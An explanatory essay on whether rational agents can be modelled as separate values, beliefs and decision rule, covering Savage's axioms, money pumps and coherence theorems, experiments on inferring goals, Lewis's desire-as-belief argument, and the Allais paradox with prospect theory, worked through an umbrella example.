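# Modelling a rational agent as separate values, beliefs and decision rule, and the case that they are entangled

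## What it means to split an agent into values, beliefs and a decision rule

Decision theory studies the reasoning behind choices. Its standard model of an agent, usually a person, has three parts: what the agent values, what the agent believes, and a rule that turns the two into a choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the standard view is that beliefs and desires completely determine what an agent chooses, though this is controversial. A model of this three-part kind is factored if one can change each part without changing the others. *Factored Cognition*, a primer from the machine-learning research organisation Ought, uses the similar term "factored cognition" for a different idea, the method of breaking a hard reasoning task into many small, mostly independent tasks.

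People's behaviour departs from the factored model in many well-known ways. The usual response is to keep the three parts and add corrections for predictable errors and random variation. Critics think the number of corrections points to a deeper fault in the model, which is that people's values, beliefs and decision-making are not separate. Whether the critics are right depends largely on what "separate" means, and the word has at least four meanings in this debate. One small decision illustrates them.

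### One choice, three parts

A walker about to set out can carry an umbrella or leave it at home, and it will either rain or stay dry. The walker puts a number on each of the four outcomes.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | 6 (under the umbrella) | 8 (a nuisance, for nothing) |
| Leave it at home | 0 (soaked) | 10 (dry, with free hands) |

These numbers are utilities, which represent how much the agent values each outcome. The agent's beliefs are represented by credences, or degrees of belief, which decision theorists usually write as probabilities between 0 and 1. If the forecast gives a 0.3 chance of rain and the walker believes it, the walker's credence is 0.3 in rain and 0.7 in a dry day.

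A decision rule is the procedure that turns credences and utilities into a choice. The most common rule is to maximise expected utility. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(carry) = 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4

EU(leave) = 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0

Carrying the umbrella scores slightly higher, so the walker carries it. For any chance of rain *p*, carrying scores 8 − 2*p* and leaving it scores 10 − 10*p*. The two scores are equal at *p* = 0.25, and below that the walker leaves the umbrella at home.

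Carrying the umbrella appears in two cells of the table, with different utilities, because an outcome has to include whatever matters to the agent. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma reports a test for this from the philosopher James Joyce: if adding some circumstance to an outcome would make the agent like it more or less, the description of the outcome is incomplete. A fuller table would have columns for wind and for whether the walker is on the way to an interview.

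The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so doubling every number in the table and adding 5 would not change any choice. The relative sizes of the gaps do matter, so a ranking of outcomes is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in its entry on expected utility, gives an example in which the chance of rain is 0.6 and the utilities are 5 for carrying an umbrella in any weather, 0 for getting wet and 10 for staying dry without it. Carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead, the outcomes would be in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

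### Changing one part at a time

If the forecast chance of rain falls to 0.2 and the walker's credence falls with it, carrying the umbrella scores 7.6 and leaving it scores 8.0. The walker therefore leaves it at home, although they mind carrying it just as much as before.

Suppose the walker's credence in rain is 0.3 again, but a sore shoulder takes a point off both carrying outcomes, making them worth 5 and 7. Carrying the umbrella now scores 6.4, against 7.0 for leaving it, so the walker again leaves the umbrella behind, this time without having changed their mind about the weather. With a sore shoulder, the walker will carry it only if their credence in rain is above 0.375.

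The decision rule can change too. Under maximin, the agent picks the act with the best worst case. The worst outcome is worth 6 with the umbrella and 0 without it, so a maximin walker carries it. An expected-utility maximiser makes the same choice at a 0.3 chance of rain. But maximin ignores how likely rain is, so the maximin walker would also carry the umbrella at a 0.01 chance.

Two credences, two sets of utilities and two rules make eight possible walkers:

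| Credence in rain | Utilities of carrying | Maximises expected utility | Uses maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 and 8 | carries (7.4 to 7.0) | carries |
| 0.2 | 6 and 8 | leaves it (8.0 to 7.6) | carries |
| 0.3 | 5 and 7 | leaves it (7.0 to 6.4) | carries |
| 0.2 | 5 and 7 | leaves it (8.0 to 6.6) | carries |

In the model, all eight walkers are possible agents, though some may be wiser than others. They illustrate recombinability, which means that any admissible credences can go with any admissible utilities and any admissible decision rule. Decision theorists rely on this property when they revise their theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a second entry titled *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), which covers rivals to expected utility. It treats the utility function, the probability function and the norm that combines them as three components, and describes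 each rival by the component it replaces or extends.

Let *C* be the set of admissible credence functions, *U* the set of admissible utility functions and *D* the set of admissible decision rules. A model of an agent is a triple (*c*, *u*, *d*) with one member from each set. The parts are recombinable if the set of admissible models is the whole product *C* × *U* × *D*, so the choice of one part never restricts the choice of the other two.

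Econometrics has a clear example of a set of allowed pairs that is not a product, because the choice of one member restricts the choice of the other. Pollock, in *Weak Exogeneity*, explains a definition by Engle, Hendry and Richard that requires two groups of parameters to be free to vary independently. His example is a farm market. This season's price responds to the quantity on sale with strength β, and the quantity responds to last season's price with strength π. Swings in price die out only if the absolute value of β times π is less than 1, so anyone who assumes a stable market can't choose the two numbers separately. If π is 2, β must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Each parameter keeps its own meaning, but some pairs of values are ruled out. Credences and utilities would also fail to be independent if, say, no admissible agent who hated getting soaked could have a credence in rain below 0.5.

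*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* points out that a way of scoring acts need not work for every pairing of credences with utilities, which is why the word "admissible" matters. Suppose the forecast gives only a range, from 0.2 to 0.4, and the walker's credence in rain is just as vague. Carrying then has an expected utility between 7.2 and 7.6, leaving has one between 6.0 and 8.0, and "maximise expected utility" no longer picks out an act. The walker needs a different rule, such as comparing the lowest expected utility of each act, which favours carrying by 7.2 to 6.0. Even the ordinary expected-utility formula needs credences that add up, so that the credence in rain equals the credence in drizzle plus the credence in a downpour. Otherwise an act's score would depend on how finely one divided the weather.

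So values, beliefs and decision rules can be freely recombined only when they fit together mathematically. This seems a small concession for defenders of the factored model, because the limits come from the form of the rule and apply to every agent. They do not create the kind of tie the critics have in mind, between a particular person's hopes and that person's forecasts.

### Four senses of "separate"

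Recombinability is a property of a model, so a theorist can build a model with freely recombinable parts however people's minds work. The other three senses involve evidence or mechanism.

The parts are identifiable if an observer could work out each one from the agent's behaviour. For example, a walker might ignore forecasts and use the Hurwicz criterion, which scores each act by a weighted average of its worst and best utilities. With a weight of 0.7 on the best case, carrying the umbrella scores 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4 and leaving it scores 7.0, the same as for the expected-utility maximiser with a 0.3 credence in rain. An observer that morning could not tell whether a walker was acting on that credence or using the Hurwicz criterion. A second morning with a 0.1 forecast of rain would separate them, because only the expected-utility maximiser would leave the umbrella behind.

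More observation does not always help identify an agent's parts, however. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study how to infer people's goals from their behaviour. They model a human as a pair made up of a reward function, which plays the part of utility, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour, errors included. The pair is drawn from the product set of all planners and all reward functions, so any planner can be combined with any reward function. Yet even an observer who knows everything the human would do in that setting cannot rule out any reward function, because for each one some planner yields the same behaviour. The model therefore has full recombinability but no identifiability, which shows that the two properties are distinct.

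An agent's values, beliefs and decision rule are causally independent if a change in one does not cause a change in another. A walker whose dread of getting soaked raises their credence in rain lacks this independence. The model still allows for someone with the same dread and a credence of only 0.3, but this walker will seldom be in that state.

David Hume called beliefs and desires "distinct existences". *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu, 2008) takes this to mean that the existence of one does not imply the existence of the other, so two people with the same beliefs may act very differently because their desires differ. The philosopher Michael Smith agrees, but holds that a belief about what one would want if one were fully rational can produce a new desire, which is a causal link from belief to value. Sinhababu rejects this and argues that reasoning can change a desire only if another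 desire is among its premises. This stricter principle applies only to reasoning. Beliefs could still alter desires in other ways, such as through habit or mood, so the principle falls well short of full causal independence.

The last sense, separate storage, means that one place or structure in the brain or machine holds what the agent values and another holds what it believes. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, asked a related question about single beliefs. They argued that common sense treats beliefs as "functionally discrete" states that people can gain or lose one at a time. In their example, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but nothing else. Older models of memory allow for this easily, because each proposition has its own node in a network, which can be deleted without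 changing the rest. They argued that if certain connectionist models of memory, built from networks of simple linked units, turn out to be right, then beliefs as common sense conceives them do not exist. They took no position on whether those models are right. Even if they are, values and beliefs could still be stored separately, since a system could blend all its beliefs together and keep them apart from its values.

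A thinker can accept separateness in one of these senses and deny it in another, and many do. Some decision theorists regard utilities and credences as only a convenient way to represent a pattern of preferences. They can recombine the parts freely without claiming that the parts are stored separately, because on their view the numbers don't correspond to anything in the head. Conversely, a machine could keep its goals in one file and its picture of the world in another, but run a process that rewrites the second file every night to suit the first. Its goals and beliefs would be stored separately, but they would not be causally independent.

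"Entangled" also has four meanings, each the denial of one meaning of "separate", and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others. For example, an experiment in which fear shifts people's credences is evidence against causal independence but not, by itself, against recombinability.

### What counts as a mistake

Suppose the walker has a 0.3 credence in rain and the utilities in the first table, and leaves the umbrella at home anyway. What has gone wrong depends on what the model is for, and *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* distinguishes three readings.

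On the descriptive reading, the model describes what ordinary agents are usually like, so the walker's choice falsifies a prediction and the model is at fault. On the normative reading, it describes how rational agents ought to be, so the walker is at fault, and more walkers like this one would not count against the theory. On the constitutive reading, it describes what it is to be an agent at all. Treating the walker as an agent then already involves looking for credences and utilities that make sense of the choice, and the most likely conclusion is that we assigned the wrong ones at first, perhaps because the walker enjoys rain.

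A well-known weakness of the constitutive reading is that some set of numbers will fit nearly any preferences. Thoma describes this worry for circular preferences, where a theorist can always remove the circle by splitting one outcome into two. Some philosophers respond by limiting which differences between outcomes a rational agent may care about. Others accept that expected utility is not a test anyone could fail, and treat it as an "organising principle" for characterising an agent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it in its entry on decision theory.

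A normative theory can set a standard for judging choices without being good advice on how to make them. Thoma points out that expected utility could be a good standard but a bad guide if people who try to calculate it do worse than people who follow simple rules of thumb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* compares this to arithmetic. Peano's axioms set the standard for a correct sum, but nobody would use them to teach a child to add, and the best lessons for children differ from the best lessons for adults.

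People depart from the model in two ways, through bias, which runs in a predictable direction, and through noise, which is random variation in choice. A walker who halves every forecast has a bias. Whenever the stated chance of rain is between 0.25 and 0.5, this walker leaves the umbrella at home, although the forecast and the walker's own utilities favour carrying it. Researchers often model noise as noisy rationality, the assumption that agents choose better options more often but not always. In the usual formula, the probability of an act is proportional to the exponential of its value. If carrying the umbrella scores 7.4 and leaving it scores 7.0, the walker carries it about 60% of the time. At a 0.9 chance of rain, when the scores are 6.2 and 1.0, the walker carries it more than 99% of the time.

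The difference matters to anyone who tries to infer values from behaviour. An observer who expects only noise, and sees the forecast-halving walker leave the umbrella behind every morning, will conclude that the walker hates carrying umbrellas or does not much mind getting wet. Armstrong and Mindermann make the general point that repeated suboptimal actions distort the inference when an observer assumes noisy rationality.

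### Four views

There are four competing views of the factored model. Some people treat it as an ideal. They think a fully rational agent would keep values, beliefs and decision rule separate, as Leonard Savage's axioms for rational preference allow, and that human failures to do so are no objection. People who favour a rational core with corrections think that humans do have the three parts, but that an accurate model of them must add particular biases and some noise. On the limited-resources view, these biases all follow from making good use of scarce attention and computing power. The entanglement view, which the AI company Conjecture published in 2023 in the essay *Human decision processes are not well factored*, is that values, beliefs and decision-making do not exist independently in people, so it is a mistake to begin a model by separating them.

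## The case for keeping the three parts separate

The best-known support for treating the factored model as an ideal is a theorem in the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

### Savage's theorem

Savage built his theory from states, outcomes and acts. A state is a description of the world detailed enough to determine the outcome of each act. An outcome is whatever the agent ends up with, and an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* (Samet and Schmeidler, 2019) retells Savage's example of a cook who has broken five eggs into a bowl for an omelette and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

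| | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette |
| Break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette | five-egg omelette |

The cook's beliefs concern the columns, and the cook's tastes concern the contents of the cells. Savage started only from preferences between acts, without assuming that the cook has numbers for either beliefs or tastes. He looked for conditions under which a theorist could work out both credences and utilities from those preferences.

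Some of his conditions, or axioms, are about consistency in general. The agent's ranking of acts has to be complete, so that for any two acts the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. It also has to be transitive, so that anyone who prefers *f* to *g* and *g* to *h* prefers *f* to *h*. Under the sure-thing principle, states in which two acts have the same outcome make no difference to the choice between them. Suppose one ticket pays £10 if it rains and nothing if it is dry, another pays nothing if it rains and £10 if it is dry, and both pay £5 if it snows. Whichever ticket someone prefers, raising the snow payment on both to £500 should not change their mind. (Many people break this principle in a famous pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais.)

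Two further axioms, which Savage labelled P3 and P4, separate tastes from beliefs. The act "*x* on *E*, else *h*" gives outcome *x* if event *E* happens and otherwise gives whatever act *h* would give.

- **P3.** For any event *E* that the agent does not rule out, the agent prefers *x* to *y* if and only if they prefer "*x* on *E*, else *h*" to "*y* on *E*, else *h*".
- **P4.** Suppose the agent prefers *x* to *y*, and also prefers *x*′ to *y*′. If they would rather have "*x* on *A*, else *y*" than "*x* on *B*, else *y*", then they would rather have "*x*′ on *A*, else *y*′" than "*x*′ on *B*, else *y*′".

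Under P3, if one outcome is better than another, it is better in every state. A walker who prefers an umbrella to sunglasses if it rains, but sunglasses to an umbrella if it is dry, violates P3. No single ranking of the two items could be called this walker's taste.

P4 requires that a person's choice of which event to bet on not depend on the prize. Someone who would rather win £10 if it rains than if the home team wins presumably thinks rain is more likely. Under P4, they must also bet on rain when the prize is £1,000 or a weekend in Paris. If they switch to the home team when the prize is a seat at the team's next match, their bets no longer show which event they think is more likely, because the seat may be worth more to them if the team is winning. P4 also rules out becoming more confident in an event because of the prize attached to it, if the change is large enough to alter which event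 the person bets on.

Savage added two technical axioms: the agent must care about something, and it must be possible to divide the states into pieces as small as one likes. He then proved that if an agent's preferences obey all the axioms, there is exactly one probability function *p*, and a utility function *u* that is unique apart from its zero and unit, such that the agent prefers acts with higher expected utility. For acts with finitely many outcomes over a finite list of events, this means:

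*f* is at least as good as *g* if and only if Σ *p*(*E*) *u*(*f* on *E*) ≥ Σ *p*(*E*) *u*(*g* on *E*)

Savage's own proof needs infinitely many states, but *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* cites later results of the same kind for finite sets.

The axioms provide a way to measure an agent's beliefs and values from its choices. To find the walker's credence in rain, an observer can offer a choice between £10 if it rains and £10 if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 has a number from 1 to *n*. If the walker chooses rain when *n* is 29 and the urn when *n* is 31, their credence in rain is between 0.29 and 0.31. By P4, any other prize would give the same answer. The observer can then use the same urn to measure the walker's tastes, assigning 0 to the worst outcome, being soaked, and 10 to the best, being dry with free hands. If the walker is indifferent between being under an umbrella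 in the rain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst, being under the umbrella is worth 6.

The theorem's converse matters more for the factored model. An agent who maximises expected utility satisfies every axiom, whatever their probability and utility functions, provided that the probability function can divide the states finely enough and the utility function does not value everything equally. Savage's theorem therefore supports letting credences and utilities vary independently, but it fixes the decision rule. Maximin, for example, breaks the sure-thing principle, because when two acts share a disaster in one state, it can ignore every difference between them in the others.

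Savage's state-independence assumption, P3, raises a problem, however, because it involves ranking outcomes outright, which he did by imagining "constant" acts that give the same outcome in every state. P3 looks false if the outcome is just "an umbrella", because umbrellas are worth more in the rain. Describing the outcome as "under an umbrella in the rain" seems to avoid this, but the constant act then has to put the walker under an umbrella in the rain on a dry day. The philosopher James Joyce, in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (1999), objects to theorems that depend on preferences over prospects a reasonable agent might regard as impossible. Without state-independence, the same preferences fit many different pairs of credences and utilities.

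Joyce's remedy keeps the parts separate in a different way. His theorem starts with two rankings, one of how likely the agent thinks things are and one of how much the agent wants them, and places axioms on each. He thinks it is "wrong-headed" to reduce the laws of rational belief to laws of rational desire. His approach seems the better foundation for anyone who wants the model with separate parts as an ideal, because it holds beliefs to their own standards and not only to the consistency of the agent's bets.

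### Money pumps

A common argument for obeying the axioms is that people who break them can lose money for nothing. Suppose a collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £1 to swap any stamp for one they like better. The collector starts with A and £10. A dealer offers C in exchange for A and £1, then B for C and £1, then A for B and £1. The collector accepts each time and ends up with A and £7. After two more rounds, the collector has A and £1.

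Credences can also lead to a guaranteed loss. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.3 and whose credence in a dry day is 0.8 will pay £3 for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains, and £8 for a ticket that pays £10 if it doesn't. They spend £11 and collect £10 whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

The dealer cannot exploit a person in this way if their hopes shape their forecasts consistently. Suppose a walker's dread of getting soaked raises their credence in rain from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowers their credence in a dry day from 0.7 to 0.4. The two credences still add up to 1, so no set of bets on the weather guarantees a loss. Money pumps and Dutch books are arguments against inconsistency, and a case against letting values influence beliefs needs a separate argument about evidence.

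Even the claim about inconsistency is disputed. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, went through the theorems people usually cite for a claim common in discussions of AI safety and found that none of them proves it. The claim is that an agent will be liable to pursue dominated strategies unless one can represent it as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Savage's theorem and the earlier one by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern link axioms to expected utility but don't involve losses. Dutch book arguments do involve losses, but constrain only credences. The complete class theorem covers dominated policies, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

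The remaining arguments are money pumps, which need assumptions of their own. Thornley mainly challenges completeness. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. This person has a preferential gap between the two. If they were indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg. They might swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, which is worse than keeping the egg. But their preferences don't force them to make the second swap. They can avoid every pump of this kind by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Thornley shows that this policy never requires them to act against their preferences, provided that their strict preferences are transitive, they know which trades are coming, and they can reason backwards from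 the later trades to the earlier ones.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has a stronger money pump, in which an agent's preferences compel the losing choice at every step. It relies on the principle that what is rational now depends only on the options still open. An agent who follows Thornley's policy breaks this principle by also considering options that are gone. The main disagreement is whether that is a fault, since Gustafsson treats the principle as a requirement of rationality, while Thornley sees no reason to expect that capable artificial agents would obey it. Critics commenting on the essay replied that we can still learn a lot about consistent agents from the theorems, and asked for a concrete example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences.

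A preferential gap would make the value part of the factored model less precise, but values and beliefs could still be separate. Instead of a single utility function, an agent with such a gap can have a partial ranking of outcomes alongside an ordinary set of credences, and either could change without the other.

A more serious objection is that even a successful coherence argument shows only that a theorist *can represent* the agent's preferences with separate credences and utilities. Defenders of the ideal can accept this, because their claim is only about good choices. But realists also hold that credences are psychologically real and help cause preferences, and they need evidence from outside the theorems to defend that claim.

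### Fewer entries to change

One reason to build an agent with separate parts is that it saves work. Consider an animal that may find itself in any of 40 places on open ground and may want any of 10 things, such as water or berries. It could get by with a table of habits, one for each combination: if at the dead tree and thirsty, go north. The table has 40 × 10 = 400 entries. Alternatively, the animal could store the positions of the 40 places and of the 10 things, and work out the direction when it needs it. That takes 40 + 10 = 50 entries and a procedure for using them. (Either way, it also needs some record of what it wants at the moment.)

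Keeping the parts separate saves the most when something changes. If the spring dries up and the animal finds water elsewhere, it changes one entry on its map, whereas a table would need up to 40 new habits, one for each place the animal might be when thirsty. If it develops a taste for salt, it adds one entry for where the salt is, whereas the table would need another 40 habits. In general, a table for *m* situations and *n* wants has *m* × *n* entries, while separate lists have *m* + *n*. Each additional factor multiplies the size of the table but only adds to the lists.

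This kind of efficiency is central to the philosopher Armin Schulz's account of how decision-making with mental representations evolved. He argues that such decision-making lets an organism adjust more easily to a changed environment.

The calculation leaves out the time and effort of working out a route, and an animal that has to escape a hawk may do better with a habit. With two places and two wants, separate storage and habits both need four entries, and the habits are quicker. The economy argument therefore supports separate storage for agents with many wants in a changing world, and we would expect such agents to keep some habits as well. Researchers can test which method a trained animal is using by making a food unattractive to it and then checking whether the animal still works to get that food.

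However, the argument does not show that the parts are causally independent. A creature whose hunger slightly distorted its map would lose some accuracy but keep most of the saving.

### Explaining other people

People treat one another as having separate beliefs and desires. By the age of five, according to Liu and Spelke (2016), children attribute beliefs and desires to others by assuming that those people planned their actions to maximize utility. If this way of explaining people works well, that is some evidence that it is roughly true.

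Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, turned the idea into a model and tested it. The model begins with a noisily rational planner, which takes a goal and a maze and chooses moves. An observer then runs the planner in reverse, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, maze) ∝ P(actions | goal, maze) × P(goal | maze)

A goal becomes more probable if someone pursuing it would have been likely to make the moves the observer saw.

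The first experiment used 99 animations of a dot, described as an intelligent alien, moving through simple mazes with three marked goals. Each animation stopped partway, and 16 people rated how likely each goal was. When the dot went around a wall that had a gap in it, people gave a low rating to the goal just behind the wall, as the model predicted, because an alien heading there would have used the gap. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths and predicted which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting place.

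Baker and colleagues compared three versions of the planner with the rule of thumb that the goal is whatever the dot has just moved towards. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings.

| Model | Goal so far | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Final goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
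| Direction of the latest move | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best fits are very close, but no single version fit best in every experiment. The goal-changing model did best in the first two experiments but failed in the third, where it treated regular detours as changes of goal. The rule of thumb came within 0.01 of the best model in the first experiment. It was wrong mainly when the latest moves were ambiguous and people relied on the earlier part of the path.

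None of these models requires the observer to infer beliefs. The alien can see the whole maze, so its beliefs match the facts and the observer has to infer only its goal. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a case where the observer must infer both. A student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers concluded that he most wanted Mexican food, although no Mexican truck was in sight, and that he had expected to find one behind the building.

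The model tested by Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues starts with a range of possible beliefs and a range of possible desires, and assumes they can be recombined. Across 73 scenarios, its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. When the researchers removed the possibility of false beliefs, the correlation fell to 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. Leaving out the effort of walking reduced the fit similarly. A rule of thumb based on movement did about as well as the full model on beliefs, at 0.77, but reached only 0.62 on desires. Observers evidently use what they infer about one part to work out the other, even though the parts are separate in the model.

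These experiments are good evidence about observers but weaker evidence about the people they observe, because the aliens and the student were moving shapes whose paths the experimenters had drawn. The experimenters also excluded five of the 78 food-truck scenarios they had produced because no rational agent would have behaved that way. People clearly have a factored theory of one another, and it is hard to believe they would rely on it so much if it were useless for predicting real behaviour. But a theory can be useful in everyday cases and still be wrong about what goes on inside people's minds, and these experiments cannot settle how far this one is right.

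### Desires and beliefs about the good

Long before there were axioms or experiments, David Hume gave a reason for separating beliefs from desires. He held that a desire, unlike a belief, does not represent anything. He also wrote that "reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions", a line that David Lewis discusses in *Desire as Belief II* (1996). In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) describe and oppose the most influential modern version of the idea, which is that beliefs are meant to match the world, whereas desires are meant to make the world match them. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference with a man shopping from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the detective's record, the record is wrong, but if it doesn't match the shopper's list, he has bought the wrong things.

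Even for a follower of Hume, some desires depend on belief. The walker wants the umbrella more when the forecast is bad. Bradley and List (2009) explain the standard picture in *Desire-as-belief revisited*. If something could come about in several ways, the strength of an agent's desire for it is the average of how much the agent wants each way, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. On this picture, only desires for fully specified outcomes do not depend on belief.

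A rival view is that desiring something is the same as believing it would be good. Credences would then fix utilities, and nobody could change their beliefs about what is good without changing what they want. In *Desire as Belief* (1988), Lewis considers a department choosing between two job candidates, Meane and Neiss. You like Neiss and can't stand Meane, but you vote for Meane because you believe that hiring the slightly better philosopher would be good. Your belief seems to have overruled your desires, but Lewis answers that you also desire to hire the best candidate. That desire is cold, meaning it comes without enthusiasm, but cold desires can also move people to act.

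He then tried to refute the rival view with a proof. Let *A* be the proposition that Meane gets the job, and let *A*° ("A-halo") be the proposition that it would be good if *A* were true. Lewis ignored degrees of goodness for simplicity. The proof concerns two claims:

- **Desire as belief:** how much you desire *A* equals your credence in *A*°.
- **Invariance:** learning that *A* is true does not change how much you desire *A*.

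Together they imply that learning *A* must never change your credence in *A*°. But ordinary learning can change it. Suppose your credences in *A* and *A*° are both 0.5 and the two are independent, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25. A reliable colleague then tells you that *A* and *A*° are not both true. The three remaining combinations now have a probability of 1/3 each, so your credence in *A*° falls to 1/3. When you then learn *A*, that Meane has got the job, it falls to 0. If your desire for *A* is your credence in *A*°, the desire has fallen too, which breaks invariance. Lewis concluded that, apart from trivial cases, desires cannot be beliefs about the good.

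Bradley and List reply that the proof works only where invariance is implausible. If whether something happens is connected with whether it would be good, news that it has happened *should* affect how much you want it. Their example is a decathlete who is poor at the 100 metres and good at the high jump, and so would like athletic merit to depend more on jumping than on sprinting. After learning that they will do well in the 100 metres, the athlete might prefer the opposite. The colleague's message about Meane creates the same kind of connection between the facts and the good. In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) go further and show that invariance conflicts with the standard form of the decision theory Lewis was using. They still reject every version of desire as belief that has only two levels of goodness.

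Bradley and List show that an agent's desires can be beliefs about what is good, without contradiction, if those beliefs are independent of its beliefs about ordinary facts. They describe each possible world by combining a complete set of ordinary facts with a complete set of facts about what is good. The agent has one probability function for the ordinary facts and another for the facts about the good, and multiplies the two probabilities to get the probability of the whole world. Learning an ordinary fact then leaves the agent's beliefs about the good unchanged.

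Lewis's proof is therefore not enough to establish Hume's distinction. But Bradley and List's way around the proof keeps much of what the factored model needs, because it allows any set of beliefs about ordinary facts to go with any set of beliefs about the good. Even if desires are a kind of belief, an agent modelled this way can change its mind about the weather without changing what it values.

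## Keeping a rational core and adding biases and noise

The factored model may describe people badly even if it is a sound ideal. Most economists who study how people actually choose have kept its three parts and modified them one at a time. Thaler (2016), a founder of behavioural economics, which draws on psychology, argues that economists still need theories of optimal choice as building blocks but should add descriptive theories drawn from data. Laibson and List (2015) describe behavioural models as ones in which people try to choose the best available option and sometimes make mistakes.

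### The Allais choices

Maurice Allais published his challenge to the sure-thing principle in 1953. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, retell the version in Savage's book, in which someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets and the prize depends on the number.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
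| Mixture | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 11% gamble | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| 10% gamble | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

People choose first between the certainty and the mixture, then between the 11% gamble and the 10% gamble. Many take the certainty and the 10% gamble. They don't want to risk losing a sure half-million, but when they will probably win nothing either way, they prefer to try for the bigger prize at nearly the same odds.

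No utility function fits both choices. Let nothing be worth 0 and $500,000 be worth 1, and call the utility of $2,500,000 *r*. Then:

- preferring the certainty to the mixture requires 1 > 0.1*r* + 0.89, so *r* must be below 1.1;
- preferring the 10% gamble to the 11% gamble requires 0.1*r* > 0.11, so *r* must be above 1.1.

Caution about money does not explain the pattern. A very cautious person has an *r* close to 1, because the extra two million adds little. That makes both the certain option and the 11% gamble attractive.

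Savage was at first drawn to the popular pair. He then noticed that, within each choice, both options pay the same on tickets 12 to 100. Both choices therefore depended on whether he would give up $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He would not, so he switched to the 11% gamble and believed he had corrected an error. But an economist predicting what people will do cannot count on them to reconsider as Savage did.

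### Gains, losses and weighted chances

In 1992 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published cumulative prospect theory, which changes both the utilities and the way they combine with probabilities. In this theory people value gains and losses from a starting point, usually what they have now, instead of their final wealth:

*v*(*x*) = *x*^α for a gain of *x*

*v*(−*x*) = −λ*x*^α for a loss of *x*

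If α is below 1, each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before. If λ is above 1, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, which psychologists call loss aversion. People also replace each probability *p* with a decision weight:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ, while γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With γ at 0.61, a 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.055 and a 99% chance gets 0.912, so people overweight small chances and underweight near-certainties.

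Take a coin toss that pays $110 on heads and costs $100 on tails. On average it gains $5. In prospect theory its value is:

0.4206 × 110^0.88 − 0.4540 × 2.25 × 100^0.88 = 26.3 − 58.8 = −32.5

The person turns it down, mostly because of λ. The same person finds a 1% chance of $1,000 as attractive as a sure $37, although the chance is worth only $10 on average.

The weights also allow the Allais choices. In a gamble with several prizes, the best prize gets the weight of its own probability. Each lower prize gets the weight of the probability of winning at least that much, minus the weight already given to better prizes. In the mixture, $2,500,000 has a weight of 0.186 and $500,000 has 0.912 − 0.186 = 0.726. The certain prize is now better than the mixture if *r* is below about 1.47, and the 10% gamble is better than the 11% gamble if *r* is above about 1.05. Any *r* between those two numbers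 fits both choices, whereas no *r* did under expected utility.

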